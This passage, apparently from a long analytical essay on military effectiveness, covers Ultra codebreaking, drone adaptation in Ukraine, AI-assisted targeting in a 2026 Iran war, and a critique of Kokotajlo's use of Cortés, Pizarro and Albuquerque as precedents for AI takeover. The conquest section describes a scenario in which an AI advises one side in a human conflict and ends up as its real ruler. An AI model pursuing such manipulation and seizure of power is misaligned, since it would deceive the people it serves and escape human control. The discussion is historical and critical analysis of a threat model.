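Biddle's statistical evidence is less direct. He found that in wars since 1900, the side with more troops won only about half the time. No large database records how armies employed their forces, so he tested a prediction of his theory instead. If better weapons widen the gap between skilled and unskilled armies, battle results should have become more varied over the century, and he found that they had. Other changes could have caused the same trend. In the case studies, Biddle already knew who had won when he judged each side's methods. But he defined those methods by things an observer can see before a battle,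 such as the depth of a defense, which makes circular reasoning easier to avoid than with Dupuy's leftover value.

### Education, coups and wealth

Biddle and Long studied possible sources of military skill in 223 twentieth-century battles, using their corrected version of the database. They measured success by the ratio of attackers to defenders killed or wounded. Numbers, tanks, aircraft, artillery and democracy together accounted for only 4% of the variation in this ratio. When they added education, relations between the army and the government, and culture, the share rose to 42%.

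Attackers from countries with more schooling than their opponents suffered fewer losses for each enemy they hit. Attackers whose country had more coups in the previous five years did worse. Governments that fear a coup often move commanders around, promote officers for loyalty and stop them from communicating with each other. These governments deliberately create some of the distortions that Wilensky found in organizations, because a well-informed army might threaten them.

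Having more soldiers made no statistically significant difference to the loss ratio. The larger side should lose proportionately less under the square law, so this is some evidence against that law. However, errors in the data make it easy to miss a real effect.

The result for education is fragile. Biddle and Long used each country's main religion as a rough measure of culture. When they left culture out, education was no longer significant and the model accounted for only 8% of the variation. The strongest cultural results came from Israel's battles with Arab armies and American battles with Japan and North Korea. Biddle and Long acknowledge that these countries may differ in some other way that matters more.

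Michael Beckley, another political scientist, found in *Economic Development and Military Effectiveness* (2010) that richer countries consistently outfought poorer ones. Once he took economic development into account, the apparent benefits of democracy, Western culture, education and good relations between soldiers and politicians disappeared or reversed. Hartley and colleagues had similarly found that Dupuy's values were most closely related to how industrialized a country was. Their evidence is much weaker, because they compared 33 social and economic measures with only eight average values, two of which compared Germany with itself.

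Wealth and skill are hard to separate. A rich country can afford fuel and ammunition for training, and its recruits are more likely to have repaired an engine or read a map. If that is how development helps, Beckley's finding is compatible with Biddle's, and wealth can partly buy skill. The side that fights better can also lose the war. North Vietnam lost far more soldiers than the United States did, but it was willing to keep fighting for longer.

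### Adaptation in Ukraine

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, both armies had years to learn from each other. Ukrainian forces received American HIMARS rocket launchers that summer and used them to destroy Russian ammunition depots. Within months, Russian commanders had moved many depots out of range and split up others. The American satellite-guided Excalibur artillery shell hit its target about 70% of the time at first. Daniel Patt, a defense researcher, told the US Congress in 2024 that Russian jamming had cut this to 6% within six weeks.

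Russia and Ukraine repeatedly adapted to each other's small attack drones. Each side jammed the other's radio signals, and drone makers responded by changing frequencies. In 2024 Russian units began using drones controlled through a long fiber-optic cable, which jamming cannot affect. Ukrainian manufacturers built their own, and both armies hung nets over supply roads to catch them.

When advantages expire this quickly, the speed of learning matters more than any single invention. Suppose a new weapon works for six weeks before the enemy finds an answer. A side that introduces a new weapon every 12 weeks has an advantage half the time, while a side that introduces one every six weeks always has one. To keep that pace, soldiers must quickly tell engineers what has stopped working, which is the learning loop Mendelson described in companies.

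A clever drone design is also of little use to an army whose factories can make only a few hundred, because armies lose drones so quickly. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defense research institute, estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 a month.

Judging by the front line, the two sides' innovations largely offset each other. Russian forces captured about 4,000 square kilometers in 2024, less than 1% of Ukraine. The biggest movements came earlier in the war and depended heavily on how the defenders were deployed. In September 2022, Ukrainian troops broke through thinly held Russian lines near Kharkiv and retook a large area within days. The following summer, with newer Western tanks, they attacked deep Russian defenses behind dense minefields in the south and gained only a few miles.

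## What knowing the enemy's plans is worth

Russia and Ukraine both learned quickly, which makes it hard to tell what an advantage in information alone was worth. The Second World War provides a cleaner test. From 1941 British codebreakers read a large share of Germany's secret radio messages, and the Germans did not find out during the war. The codebreakers also lost and regained access to particular ciphers, so historians can compare the months when Britain could read the messages with the months when it could not.

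### From intercept to action

Ultra was the British codename for intelligence from the more important enemy ciphers. Much of it came from Enigma, a machine that scrambled German messages according to a setting, or key, that changed every day. Hinsley (1993), in *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, recalls that at one point the Germans were using about fifty Enigma keys at the same time. Hinsley worked at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking center, and later became the official historian of British wartime intelligence. Bletchley's staff grew from about 120 in 1939 to about 7,000 in early 1944, and its engineers built machines to search for the keys. On a good day the staff found the most urgent keys by breakfast and could then read the rest of that day's messages as soon as they came in.

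A decrypt had to reach a commander who could use it without revealing its source. Before the British attacked a supply ship in the Mediterranean, they sent an aircraft or submarine to "discover" it and let the enemy overhear the sighting report. According to Hinsley, the Germans and Italians concluded that Britain had 400 submarines, when it had 25.

Any of these steps could fail. In an earlier lecture with the same title, Hinsley (1992) says Bletchley read many German messages during the 1940 campaigns in Norway and France, but the British had no secure way to get them to commanders. In late 1944 decrypts reached commanders, and he thinks the Allies might have avoided their defeat at Arnhem and the surprise in the Ardennes by considering the decrypts more carefully.

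### Steering convoys around submarines

Britain depended on supplies that crossed the Atlantic in convoys, which German submarines, or U-boats, tried to intercept. When Bletchley could read the U-boats' orders, the navy steered convoys around them. The table is based on the figures and descriptions in Hinsley's lecture.

| Period | Could Bletchley read the Atlantic U-boats' messages? | Allied shipping losses |
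|---|---|---|
| March–June 1941 | Only from June | 282,000 tons a month |
| July–December 1941 | Yes | 120,000 tons a month |
| Autumn 1942 | No | Huge increase on the convoy routes |
| December 1942–February 1943 | Yes | Marked fall |
| March 1943 | Mostly | Close to a level that would have disrupted British supplies |
| April–May 1943 | Yes | Ships sunk in convoy down by two thirds |

Losses generally fell when the codebreakers could read German messages, but other things changed at the same time. In late 1941 Germany moved 21 U-boats, a third of its operational fleet, to the Mediterranean. Hinsley argues that Ultra caused this move too, by helping the British sink so many supply ships there. He cites a calculation that Ultra saved about 1.5 million tons of shipping, or 350 ships, in the second half of 1941. The Germans were also reading a British convoy cipher until the end of 1942, so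 the advantage was not completely one-sided.

Knowing the U-boats' positions had helped the British route convoys around them, but by March 1943 there were too many U-boats at sea to avoid. To defeat them, the Allies needed aircraft that could cover the middle of the ocean, better radar and small aircraft carriers. With these, they went on the attack, using Ultra to help find the U-boats, which suffered such heavy losses that Germany withdrew them from the North Atlantic in May.

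### How much Ultra shortened the war

In his 1993 talk, Hinsley estimates that Ultra shortened the war in Europe by at least two years and probably by four. He does not think it won the war. Britain survived until June 1941 with little help from it, the Soviet Union survived the first German offensives, and he thinks those two countries and the United States would eventually have won without it.

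In North Africa, the British used Ultra to sink the ships supplying the German commander Erwin Rommel. Without it, Hinsley thinks, Rommel would have taken Egypt in the summer of 1942, and the Allies would have needed at least another year to conquer North Africa. They could have skipped that campaign and prepared to invade France instead, but a stronger U-boat fleet would have delayed the build-up in Britain. Either way, he argues, the Normandy landings could not have taken place in June 1944. He puts the earliest likely date at 1946, by which time Germany would have finished its coastal defenses and brought new submarines and jet aircraft into service.

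He also thinks the landings needed Ultra to succeed. Before they sailed, the Allies had estimated the identity and location of 58 German divisions in the west, and only two of their errors mattered in the fighting. They did not know exactly where one armored division was, which Hinsley calls the decisive reason they failed to take Caen in the first two days. They also missed an infantry division on the coast, which delayed their advance from Omaha beach. A dozen such errors might have been disastrous.

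The estimate's main weakness is that it leaves out the atomic bomb and the possibility that the Soviet army would have defeated Germany without a landing in France. Asked about the bomb, Hinsley called the question too speculative for proper counterfactual history, but conceded that the chance of the Allies using it on Germany would have been quite high. The United States had a working bomb by July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. If, without Ultra, atomic bombs had ended the war in Europe that winter, then Ultra shortened it by less than a year.

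Hinsley's own estimates of how much Bletchley shortened the war varied. The British Academy's *Hinsley, Francis Harry, 1918-1998* gives his view as "certainly one year" and perhaps two. A letter to the journal *Cryptologia*, *The German Enigma Cipher Machine*, adds that he gave the 1993 talk without knowing that anyone would submit it for publication. John Ferris, who wrote the official history of Britain's signals intelligence agency, told the BBC that Bletchley was "not the war winner that a lot of Brits think it is" (*Bletchley Park's contribution to WW2 'over-rated'*). Hinsley would have agreed. An estimate of a year or so seems easier to defend than four, and it would still have been an enormous achievement for a staff of 7,000.

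### Midway and Crete

In May 1942, American codebreakers in Hawaii learned that Japan was about to attack a place it called AF. They suspected this was Midway, an American island base in the Pacific. To check, they had the garrison report by uncoded radio that its water plant had broken down, and a Japanese message soon mentioned that AF was short of water. Admiral Chester Nimitz sent three aircraft carriers to wait nearby, one of them after only about three days of repairs.

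Japan attacked Midway with four carriers and lost all of them, while the Americans lost one, but the battle was close. Most of the American carriers' torpedo bombers were lost without scoring a hit, and one group of dive-bombers found the Japanese carriers only because its leader followed a lone Japanese destroyer. Codebreaking let Nimitz put his ships in the right place, but his pilots still had to find the carriers and sink them.

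The defenders of Crete had even better information in May 1941. Ultra gave them full details of the German airborne invasion plan in time to prepare. General Bernard Freyberg had about 40,000 British, Commonwealth and Greek troops, and the Germans landed about 22,000. But on the first night, a New Zealand battalion that had lost contact with some of its companies withdrew from the high ground above Maleme airfield. The Germans took the airfield, flew in reinforcements and captured the island. They lost so many paratroopers that Hitler never again attempted an airborne invasion on that scale.

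Historians disagree about why the warning did not save Crete. Antony Beevor argued in *Crete* (1991) that Freyberg misread a decrypt and kept too many troops on the coast to meet an invasion by sea. Freyberg's son Paul wrote that his father wanted to strengthen the airfield but could not, because moving troops might have revealed that the British were reading German messages. The defenders were also short of radios and heavy weapons, and the air force had withdrawn its last fighters the day before the attack. Hinsley recalled that Bletchley's staff felt, for the first time in the war, that commanders had wasted their work, though he later thought the staff might have been wrong.

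Nimitz could act on his warning by moving ships he already had. Freyberg could have used his decrypts to place his troops better, but he would still have lacked aircraft.

### Force and foreknowledge

The military historian John Keegan examined cases from Nelson's time to the late 20th century in *Intelligence in War* (2003). He argued that intelligence has to pass through five stages before it can influence a battle: acquisition, delivery, acceptance, interpretation and implementation. Even then, the two sides have to fight. Keegan concluded that "it is force, not fraud or forethought, that counts".

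The North African campaign gives some support to the view that knowing the enemy's plans matters less than having the forces to act on them. At the end of 1941, German aircraft made the British base at Malta almost useless for attacking Axis supply ships. Hinsley says this cancelled out the value of the shipping decrypts, although Bletchley could still read the messages. At El Alamein in October 1942, the British had about five times as many tanks and aircraft as their opponents, which Hinsley thinks mattered more than Ultra, the intelligence from Bletchley's decrypts.

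Bruce Berkowitz, who reviewed the book for the Hoover Institution, thinks Keegan's cases could support the opposite conclusion. In the American Civil War, Stonewall Jackson used his better knowledge of the ground to evade a much stronger Union force. Keegan emphasizes that the larger force eventually wore the Confederates down, while Berkowitz points to how long they used their knowledge to hold it off. He also calls Keegan's method almost a tautology. A historian who breaks a battle into many causes will rarely find that any one of them decided it, so the same method could also show that force doesn't decide battles.

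Berkowitz also complains that Keegan says little about wars after 1945. Bombs dropped from high altitude used to miss by miles, but by the time of the review about 80% of satellite-guided bombs hit their targets. An army with such weapons can destroy almost anything it can locate, so knowing where targets are becomes much more valuable. In *Intelligence in War*, a review with the same title as the book, Warner adds that Keegan omits the intelligence that national leaders use to set policy. But Warner accepts the main thesis and knows of no working historian of intelligence who disputes it.

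### Why warnings keep failing

The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that better intelligence agencies cannot prevent every surprise attack. In his view, analysts usually detect the relevant facts, and most major failures occur because leaders dismiss correct warnings.

Betts thought that the usual remedies either take too much of leaders' time or create new problems. For example, an agency that always assumes the worst will raise many false alarms. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 crises lead to an attack, and analysts raise an alarm before 90% of attacks and in 10% of the other crises. They will give 9 correct warnings and 99 false ones, so a leader who ignores an alarm will be right 92% of the time. If the analysts cut false alarms to 1% of the other crises while still catching 90% of attacks, nearly half of their warnings will be correct. These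 invented figures show that better analysis can make warnings much more reliable and still leave leaders with reason to doubt them.

Ariel Levite disagreed in *Intelligence and Strategic Surprises* (1987). He compared Pearl Harbor with Midway and concluded that leaders do respond when a warning is good enough. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the United States and Japan were already at war before Midway and nobody needed convincing that Japan might attack. In *Spying Blind* (2007), Zegart put more blame on organization. She identified 23 occasions when the CIA or FBI might have disrupted the plot behind the September 11 attacks, although such occasions are much easier to recognize afterwards.

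Nobody knows how often warnings succeed. Grabo points out in *Warning Intelligence* that we can rarely prove a good forecast averted a disaster, since "a non-event attracts no attention". Betts argues convincingly that some failures are inevitable, but lists of famous failures cannot show how common failures are.

### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. They used Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that uses AI to process intelligence and help choose targets. In the first 24 hours they struck more than 1,000 targets and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that the number of targets struck reached 13,000 within a month.

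That first morning, missiles also hit a primary school in the town of Minab, beside a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Brumfiel (2026) reported for NPR that satellite images showed the school was walled off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. An American analyst noticed the change years before the war and recorded it in a digital tool, according to a Bloomberg report that Shafirko (2026) summarizes for Russian state television. But the tool was not linked to the database the military uses to select targets, so commanders never received the information. Wilensky described this kind of loss in the 1960s, and it could have happened without any AI.

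AI's share of the blame is still in dispute. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarizes Bloomberg's account of an unreleased Pentagon review, which lists old intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. The headline therefore goes further than the findings. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general who had no part in the inquiry, believes a human made the final decision. Even if he is right, that person may have relied on what the software displayed.

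Speed makes such errors harder to catch. If an analyst needs two hours to confirm what a building is now used for, checking 1,000 targets takes 2,000 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 250 analysts. Planners can do much of this checking before a war, but they have to repeat it as buildings change. AI may also help with the checking. After the strike, the US command for the Middle East tightened its procedures and began using AI more widely to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

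The strikes did not bring a quick political victory. In June, *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives* (Turse, 2026) concluded that President Trump had achieved none of his stated goals. In late November, Khamenei's son was leading Iran, and the country was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that tried to pass through the Strait of Hormuz. Trump acknowledged that the war had probably contributed to his party's midterm losses. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

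Slower targeting might not have produced a better result. *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (Arquilla, 2026) describes the war as one of a long series of strategic air power failures, most of which did not involve AI. In Baldwin's terms, the United States had a great deal of power to destroy things in Iran but much less over what the Iranian government would do next.

### Prediction and judgment

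Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, argue that AI will make people more important in war. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. An AI system can predict whether it will rain, but someone has to decide whether staying dry is worth the trouble of carrying an umbrella. As AI makes prediction easier, good data and clear judgment become more valuable because they complement it. Armies often lack the plentiful data and fairly clear goals that businesses such as Amazon have, and their enemies try to deceive them.

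Judgment has a precise meaning in the economic research behind this argument. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2017), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, define it as working out the payoffs of an action in each possible situation. Suppose an AI system estimates a probability p that a building is military. Let the benefit of destroying a military building be 1 and the harm of destroying a school be L. A strike is worthwhile only if p × 1 is greater than (1 − p) × L, which means:

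p > L / (1 + L)

The commander should be more than 90% sure before striking if the harm is 9 times the benefit, and more than 99% sure if it is 99 times the benefit. Better sensors and models can improve the probability estimate, but satellite images don't show how to value the harm. If a system proposes 1,000 targets a day, someone also has to apply that standard 1,000 times a day.

As AI improves, it may turn some judgment into prediction. A system could study which strikes a commander has approved and learn to predict whether the commander will approve the next one. That should work best for decisions that commanders make often, under goals that stay the same. Few leaders decide more than once or twice whether to start a war or what to accept in order to end it, so a system would have few examples to learn from.

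## How small groups conquered large empires

The United States could destroy targets across Iran without gaining control of its government. In the early 1500s, by contrast, small groups of Spanish soldiers took over governments whose armies they could not have beaten alone. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020), an essay for AI Impacts, uses two of these conquests and a Portuguese campaign in the Indian Ocean as evidence about AI.

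He claims that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world quickly, even if it starts with a minuscule share of the world's resources, knows little about the region and quarrels internally. It needs better technology, strategy and diplomacy than its opponents, but not that much better. He was answering people who thought an AI could take over only by becoming stronger than the rest of the world combined. He calls the cases suggestive but says they prove nothing about AI.

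### Mexico, Peru and the Indian Ocean

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, and more than 200,000 of them lived in its capital, Tenochtitlan. After some fighting, Cortés allied with Tlaxcala, an independent state surrounded by Aztec territory. In November he entered Tenochtitlan as a guest of its ruler, Moctezuma, took him hostage and governed through him for several months.

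This arrangement collapsed in 1520. The governor of Cuba sent a larger Spanish force under Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest Cortés. Cortés left the city, defeated Narváez and added the survivors to his own army. While he was away, his men in the city massacred Aztec nobles at a festival, and the city rose against them. Moctezuma died, and the Spaniards fought their way out at night with heavy losses. Cortés came back the following May with about 1,000 Spaniards, 13 small warships for the lake around the city, and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies. Tenochtitlan fell in August 1521, after an eleven-week siege.

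Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 men, as its ruler, Atahualpa, was winning a civil war against his brother. Pizarro invited Atahualpa to a meeting, ambushed his unarmed attendants and captured him. Inca officials obeyed Atahualpa's orders for months while he was a prisoner. Pizarro then killed Atahualpa, allied with some of the Inca generals and took the capital, Cuzco, in 1533. He ruled through another member of the royal family, Manco Inca, who escaped in 1536 and led a rebellion. Manco's forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake Cuzco, and the last Inca stronghold held out until 1572.

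Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese governor, usually had about a thousand European soldiers. He planned to seize the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean. *Reassessing Portuguese military superiority in Asia in the sixteenth century* (de Jesus, 2021) reports that he took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511, but failed to take Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, in 1513. He took Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, in 1515. Kokotajlo writes that Albuquerque had completed his plan by 1513, which overstates his progress.

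### Who did the fighting

Spaniards made up only about 1% of the army that besieged Tenochtitlan. Kokotajlo gives estimates of 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors, so the two coalitions may have been similar in size. Cortés needed to find people who already wanted to fight the Aztecs, rather than beat an empire with only 500 men. If the Spaniards had fought alone at odds of 100 to 1, each would have had to be 10,000 times as effective as an opponent under Lanchester's square law.

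The Tlaxcalans had wanted to defeat the Aztecs for decades. They fought Cortés before they joined him, and HistoryNet describes one of their lords, Xicotencatl the Elder, as looking for powerful allies just as Cortés was. *The Reconquest of Mexico* (Fitch, 2004) recounts that after the flight from Tenochtitlan, the Spaniards were so weak that they had to buy food and water with the gold they had carried out. Tlaxcala could probably have destroyed them then, but its lords decided to continue the war against the Aztecs.

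In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), the historian Matthew Restall argues that native people saw the conquest as a civil war in which Spaniards played an important but secondary part. In *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, a review of eight recent books, Dyck (2024) reports that Restall now has doubts even about the phrase "native allies", because many local leaders created the alliances themselves. Dyck considers it misleading to ask how a few Spaniards defeated massive armies.

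In his 2020 talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". Each victory brings allies for the next battle, so a small group can start with one opponent and work upward. He imagines an AI doing something similar by advising one side in a human conflict and becoming the real ruler by the time that side has won.

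But if the Tlaxcalans were also using the Spaniards, Cortés's success is weaker evidence of superior skill. Tlaxcala got rid of its main enemy and kept its own local government under Spanish rule. The conquest was also slower than the fall of the capital suggests. The American Historical Association's *Some Interpretive Ideas* says Spain took the rest of the century to conquer what is now Mexico.

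Albuquerque depended on local help too. *Indigenous Assistance in the Establishment of Portuguese Power in Asia* (1980) reports that he used mercenaries, war elephants and even musicians from the region at Goa, and attributes European success largely to exploiting local conflicts. Old accounts also exaggerate the odds. Chroniclers wrote that about 100 Portuguese defended Cochin, in southern India, against 80,000 men in 1504. De Jesus puts the attackers at 5,000 at most and the Portuguese at about 130, fighting alongside the army of Cochin. That reduces the odds from 800 to 1 to less than 40 to 1, before counting the local soldiers.

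Sharman (2018) argues in *Myths of military revolution* that before the Industrial Revolution Europeans expanded by winning local support and, above all, by deferring to powerful states. For example, a Chinese fleet defeated the Portuguese in 1522, and Portuguese merchants settled in Macau in the 1550s with Chinese permission and later paid rent. De Jesus agrees with Sharman that the Portuguese succeeded by holding coastal strongholds where local politics was fragmented. But he disagrees that Europeans fought almost entirely differently abroad than in Europe, because Albuquerque trained pikemen and gunners in formations from the Italian wars.

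### Disease and disorder

Commenters on Kokotajlo's essay objected that he had underrated disease. Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520 with Narváez's expedition and killed Moctezuma's successor within months. In the Andes, an epidemic that was probably also smallpox killed the Inca emperor and his heir, which led to the civil war that Pizarro found when he arrived.

Kokotajlo replies that Cortés had taken control of Tenochtitlan before smallpox arrived, that the disease also killed his Tlaxcalan allies, and that Albuquerque had no help from disease. He adds that if Cortés took over a region with 10,000 times as many people as he had, and an epidemic had destroyed 90% of its strength, he would still have overcome a force 1,000 times as strong as his own.

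The arithmetic is valid only if a state loses strength in proportion to its population. An epidemic that kills rulers, commanders and farmers within a few months may weaken a state far more than the death toll alone would suggest, because the survivors cannot organize. The figure of 1,000 also includes everyone in the region as an opponent, though many fought for Cortés.

For a while Kokotajlo accepted that his claim might hold only in times of chaos, but he withdrew the caveat after reading more history. The caveat seems right for Peru, where Pizarro could exploit a war that an epidemic had started. It is less necessary for Mexico, where Tlaxcala had been hostile to the Aztecs long before smallpox arrived. Disease may matter most in explaining why the Spaniards, and not their allies, ended up in charge. Over the following century the native population of central Mexico fell by perhaps 80%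 or more, while settlers kept arriving from Spain.

### Steel, horses and ships

Kokotajlo's description of the technological advantage as modest is hard to defend for the Americas. Neither the Aztecs nor the Inca had steel or horses, and Aztec blades of volcanic glass could cut deeply but broke against metal. In *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, after reading a long history of both conquests, Kokotajlo ranked horses as the most useful technology in Mexico, followed by steel armor and steel weapons. He thought the warships on the lake might also have been necessary. Guns mattered less, and De Jesus quotes the military historian John Guilmartin, who wrote that "the Spanish could probably have overthrown the Incas without gunpowder."

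These weapons did not make the Spaniards invincible. Many of them exchanged their steel armor for Aztec cotton armor, which was more comfortable and almost as good. Between 2,500 and 3,000 Spanish infantry eventually served in the war against the Aztecs, and about 1,800 Spaniards died, 1,000 of them in battle, according to doc.surf's *Spanish conquest of the Aztec Empire*. Manco's rebels found that horses were much less dangerous in narrow mountain passes, where men could roll boulders onto them from the slopes.

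Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have conquered Mexico, and concludes that the Spaniards must have had some other advantage. It may have been their position as outsiders rather than cunning. A local band would have belonged to one side of old quarrels, whereas Cortés could offer himself as an ally to any city that resented the Aztecs.

In the Indian Ocean, the military gap was modest, and Portugal's gains were smaller. Its ships were strong enough to carry heavy guns, while some local ships had no iron nails in their hulls. On land, Portugal's advantage had mostly disappeared by the 1540s. An official reported in 1546 that smugglers had supplied more than 130 Portuguese cannons to kingdoms around Cochin. The next year, Governor João de Castro landed 1,800 men to fight about 5,000 of the Sultan of Gujarat's troops. When the Sultan's troops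 retreated, Castro suspected a trap and returned to his boats.

### Experience and help from home

Kokotajlo thinks the conquistadors were good at strategy and diplomacy because they had practiced. Spain had conquered the Canary Islands and much of the Caribbean before Cortés sailed, and Portugal had been raiding and building forts along the African coast for generations. Restall likewise describes a standard procedure of seizing a ruler, finding a local ally and interpreter, and using conspicuous violence. Pizarro interviewed Cortés before leaving for Peru, where the Inca had heard nothing about what had happened to the Aztecs.

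This is a fairly pure example of organizational intelligence. The Spaniards had a shared memory of earlier conquests, so an ordinary commander could use methods that others had tested. The Inca had to learn from their own defeats. This doesn't mean the Spaniards reasoned better. According to the news outlet ICT's review of the book, Restall rejects the idea that the Spaniards beat the Aztecs, who were skilled diplomats themselves, by sheer cunning. He attributes their defeat to disease, political rivalries and Spanish steel.

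Kokotajlo tested his own view by writing down predictions before he read the history. He predicted that the Aztecs would be worse at diplomacy, but marked the result "unclear". Their spies had sent excellent reports about Cortés from the time he arrived, but the Aztecs lacked experience of cavalry, cannons and fighting at night. Kokotajlo's source, a work by William Prescott from the 1840s, weakens the test because, according to Dyck, modern historians have been trying to get away from Prescott's heroic picture of the Spaniards.

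Kokotajlo also says the conquerors more or less succeeded without support from home. That's true if it means Spain never sent a national army. But the Spanish infantry in Mexico eventually numbered at least five times Cortés's original force, and many of the newcomers had come with Narváez to arrest Cortés. Albuquerque received regular reinforcements from Portugal. All three men could also claim to represent a powerful king, which made local rulers more willing to receive them.

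### Expeditions that failed

Famous conquests are a biased sample, because few people write about expeditions that failed. Kokotajlo replies that three conquerors, Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque, are unlikely to have come from one small region within a few decades by coincidence. He had not heard of Albuquerque when he began the essay, but after thinking about Cortés and Pizarro he predicted that there would be a third case, searched and found one. He also notes that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, so there were no others of that size there that the Spaniards could have failed to conquer.

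This is a fair answer to the charge that Kokotajlo picked three lucky men from all of history. But anyone who looks for another conqueror will usually find one, without learning much about how many tried. When an audience member at his talk asked about failures, he guessed that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died.

In 1528 Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men, and only four survived. Pedro de Alvarado, who had fought beside Cortés, took an army across the Andes in 1534 to seize the northern Inca lands. Many of his native porters and servants froze to death in the snow, and he learned that another Spaniard had already founded a city at Quito. Both leaders had horses, steel and experience of Mexico. But Florida had no empire for Narváez to take over, with stores of food and officials who would obey a captured king.

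The Mapuche of southern Chile, who had no single ruler for the Spaniards to capture, show how much this mattered. In 1553 their leader Lautaro, who had learned about horses as a servant of the Spanish governor, defeated and killed him. The Mapuche became skilled riders, forced the Spaniards to abandon seven towns after an uprising in 1598, and kept most of their independence until Chile's army conquered them in the 1880s.

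Portugal's invasion of Morocco in 1578 failed even though Morocco had a throne to seize and a disputed succession. King Sebastian took roughly 17,000 men, about 100 times as many as Pizarro had, and allied with a deposed sultan. But few Moroccans joined them. The reigning sultan had a larger army with plenty of guns, and Moroccans had been fighting the Portuguese for more than 150 years. Sebastian died in the battle, and nearly all his men were killed or captured. Two years later the king of Spain took the Portuguese crown.

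### The East India Company

StrategyPage, a military website, criticizes Sharman's book *Empires of the Weak* for not explaining how the British came to rule India. The East India Company, an English trading firm chartered in 1600, had no success at first. In 1686 it went to war with the Mughal Empire, which ruled most of India, and lost. Its envoys had to beg the emperor for a pardon and pay a fine. After that emperor died in 1707, the empire broke up into states that fought one another.

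In 1757, Robert Clive led about 3,000 of the East India Company's soldiers, most of them Indian, against some 50,000 men under the ruler of Bengal. Clive had made a secret deal with Mir Jafar, one of the ruler's commanders, whose troops stood aside during the battle. Powerful local bankers supported the plot. The Company put Mir Jafar on the throne, and in 1765 it obtained the right to collect Bengal's taxes.

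Those taxes, along with loans from Indian bankers, paid for a much larger army. By the early nineteenth century the Company had around 200,000 soldiers, most of them Indian, and regular pay helped it keep them. Rivals soon copied its methods. The southern state of Mysore trained infantry in the European style and destroyed a Company force in 1780. But the Company had the money to raise another army after a defeat, and it beat Mysore in their fourth war, in 1799. It did not conquer the Punjab until 1849, 92 years after Clive's victory.

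Organization helped the Company last that long. It appointed a new governor when one died, while an Indian ruler's relatives might fight over the succession. The Company accumulated money, soldiers and territory slowly, and relied much less on surprise than Pizarro did in his ambush.

### When cunning works

The table compares these campaigns on three conditions that seem to have helped a small force turn skill into control.

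| Campaign | Were the opponents divided? | Could the invaders take over a working government? | Were their methods unfamiliar? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico, 1519–1521 | Yes | Yes, for some months | Yes | Conquest |
| Peru, 1532–1533 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Conquest |
| Indian Ocean, 1510–1515 | Yes | In some ports | At first | Ports, but little land |
| Southern Chile, from the 1550s | Partly | No | At first | Long Mapuche independence |
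| Morocco, 1578 | Yes, but few joined the invaders | Yes | No | Portuguese defeat |
| Mughal Empire, 1686–1690 | Partly | No | No | Company defeat |
| Bengal, 1757 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Company rule |

Seven cases are too few to show how much each condition contributed, and it is easy to see a state as divided once one knows that it fell. The comparison between the Company's two wars is the most useful because the invader was the same. The Company improved its army between the wars, but its opponent changed much more, from an empire that could close the Company's trading posts to a province whose bankers and generals wanted a new ruler.

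Divisions within an empire help a small invading force by supplying soldiers it could never bring itself. A centralized government also helps, because whoever controls the top can use its existing officials and taxes. Capturing the Inca ruler was extremely valuable to Pizarro for this reason, while capturing a Mapuche leader would have gained him one group of followers.

Unfamiliar methods stop being an advantage as opponents learn, which took only a few years in Peru. The people of Bengal had known the Company for more than a century, so its weapons did not surprise them, but Mir Jafar and the bankers misjudged its intentions. They expected to pay it for removing a ruler they disliked and then to run Bengal themselves, much as the Tlaxcalans had expected to gain from the fall of Tenochtitlan.

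## What capable states gain, and why authority depends on consent

Pizarro and Clive gained power by taking over governments that already worked. How well a government works also affects how much its country produces, and so how many soldiers and schools it can pay for. Economies seem to grow faster in better-organized states, but researchers disagree about how much of that growth the organization causes.

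### Competent officials

The German sociologist Max Weber argued in the early twentieth century that capitalism does best under a bureaucracy that hires on merit and offers predictable careers. Evans and Rauch (1999), in *Bureaucracy and Growth*, tested this idea on 35 developing countries. They asked 126 experts about the countries' main economic agencies, including whether officials had to pass an exam and could expect promotion. Because the experts described the agencies rather than rating their quality, they were less likely to call a bureaucracy good just because its country got rich.

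Countries with higher scores grew faster between 1970 and 1990, with a correlation of 0.67. The scores had almost no relationship with how rich the countries were at the start, so wealth probably hadn't produced the better bureaucracies. But the link shrank by more than half when Evans and Rauch accounted for Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, which had very good bureaucracies and grew extraordinarily fast. The experts also answered in the mid-1990s, when they already knew which countries had succeeded, so hindsight may have influenced the scores.

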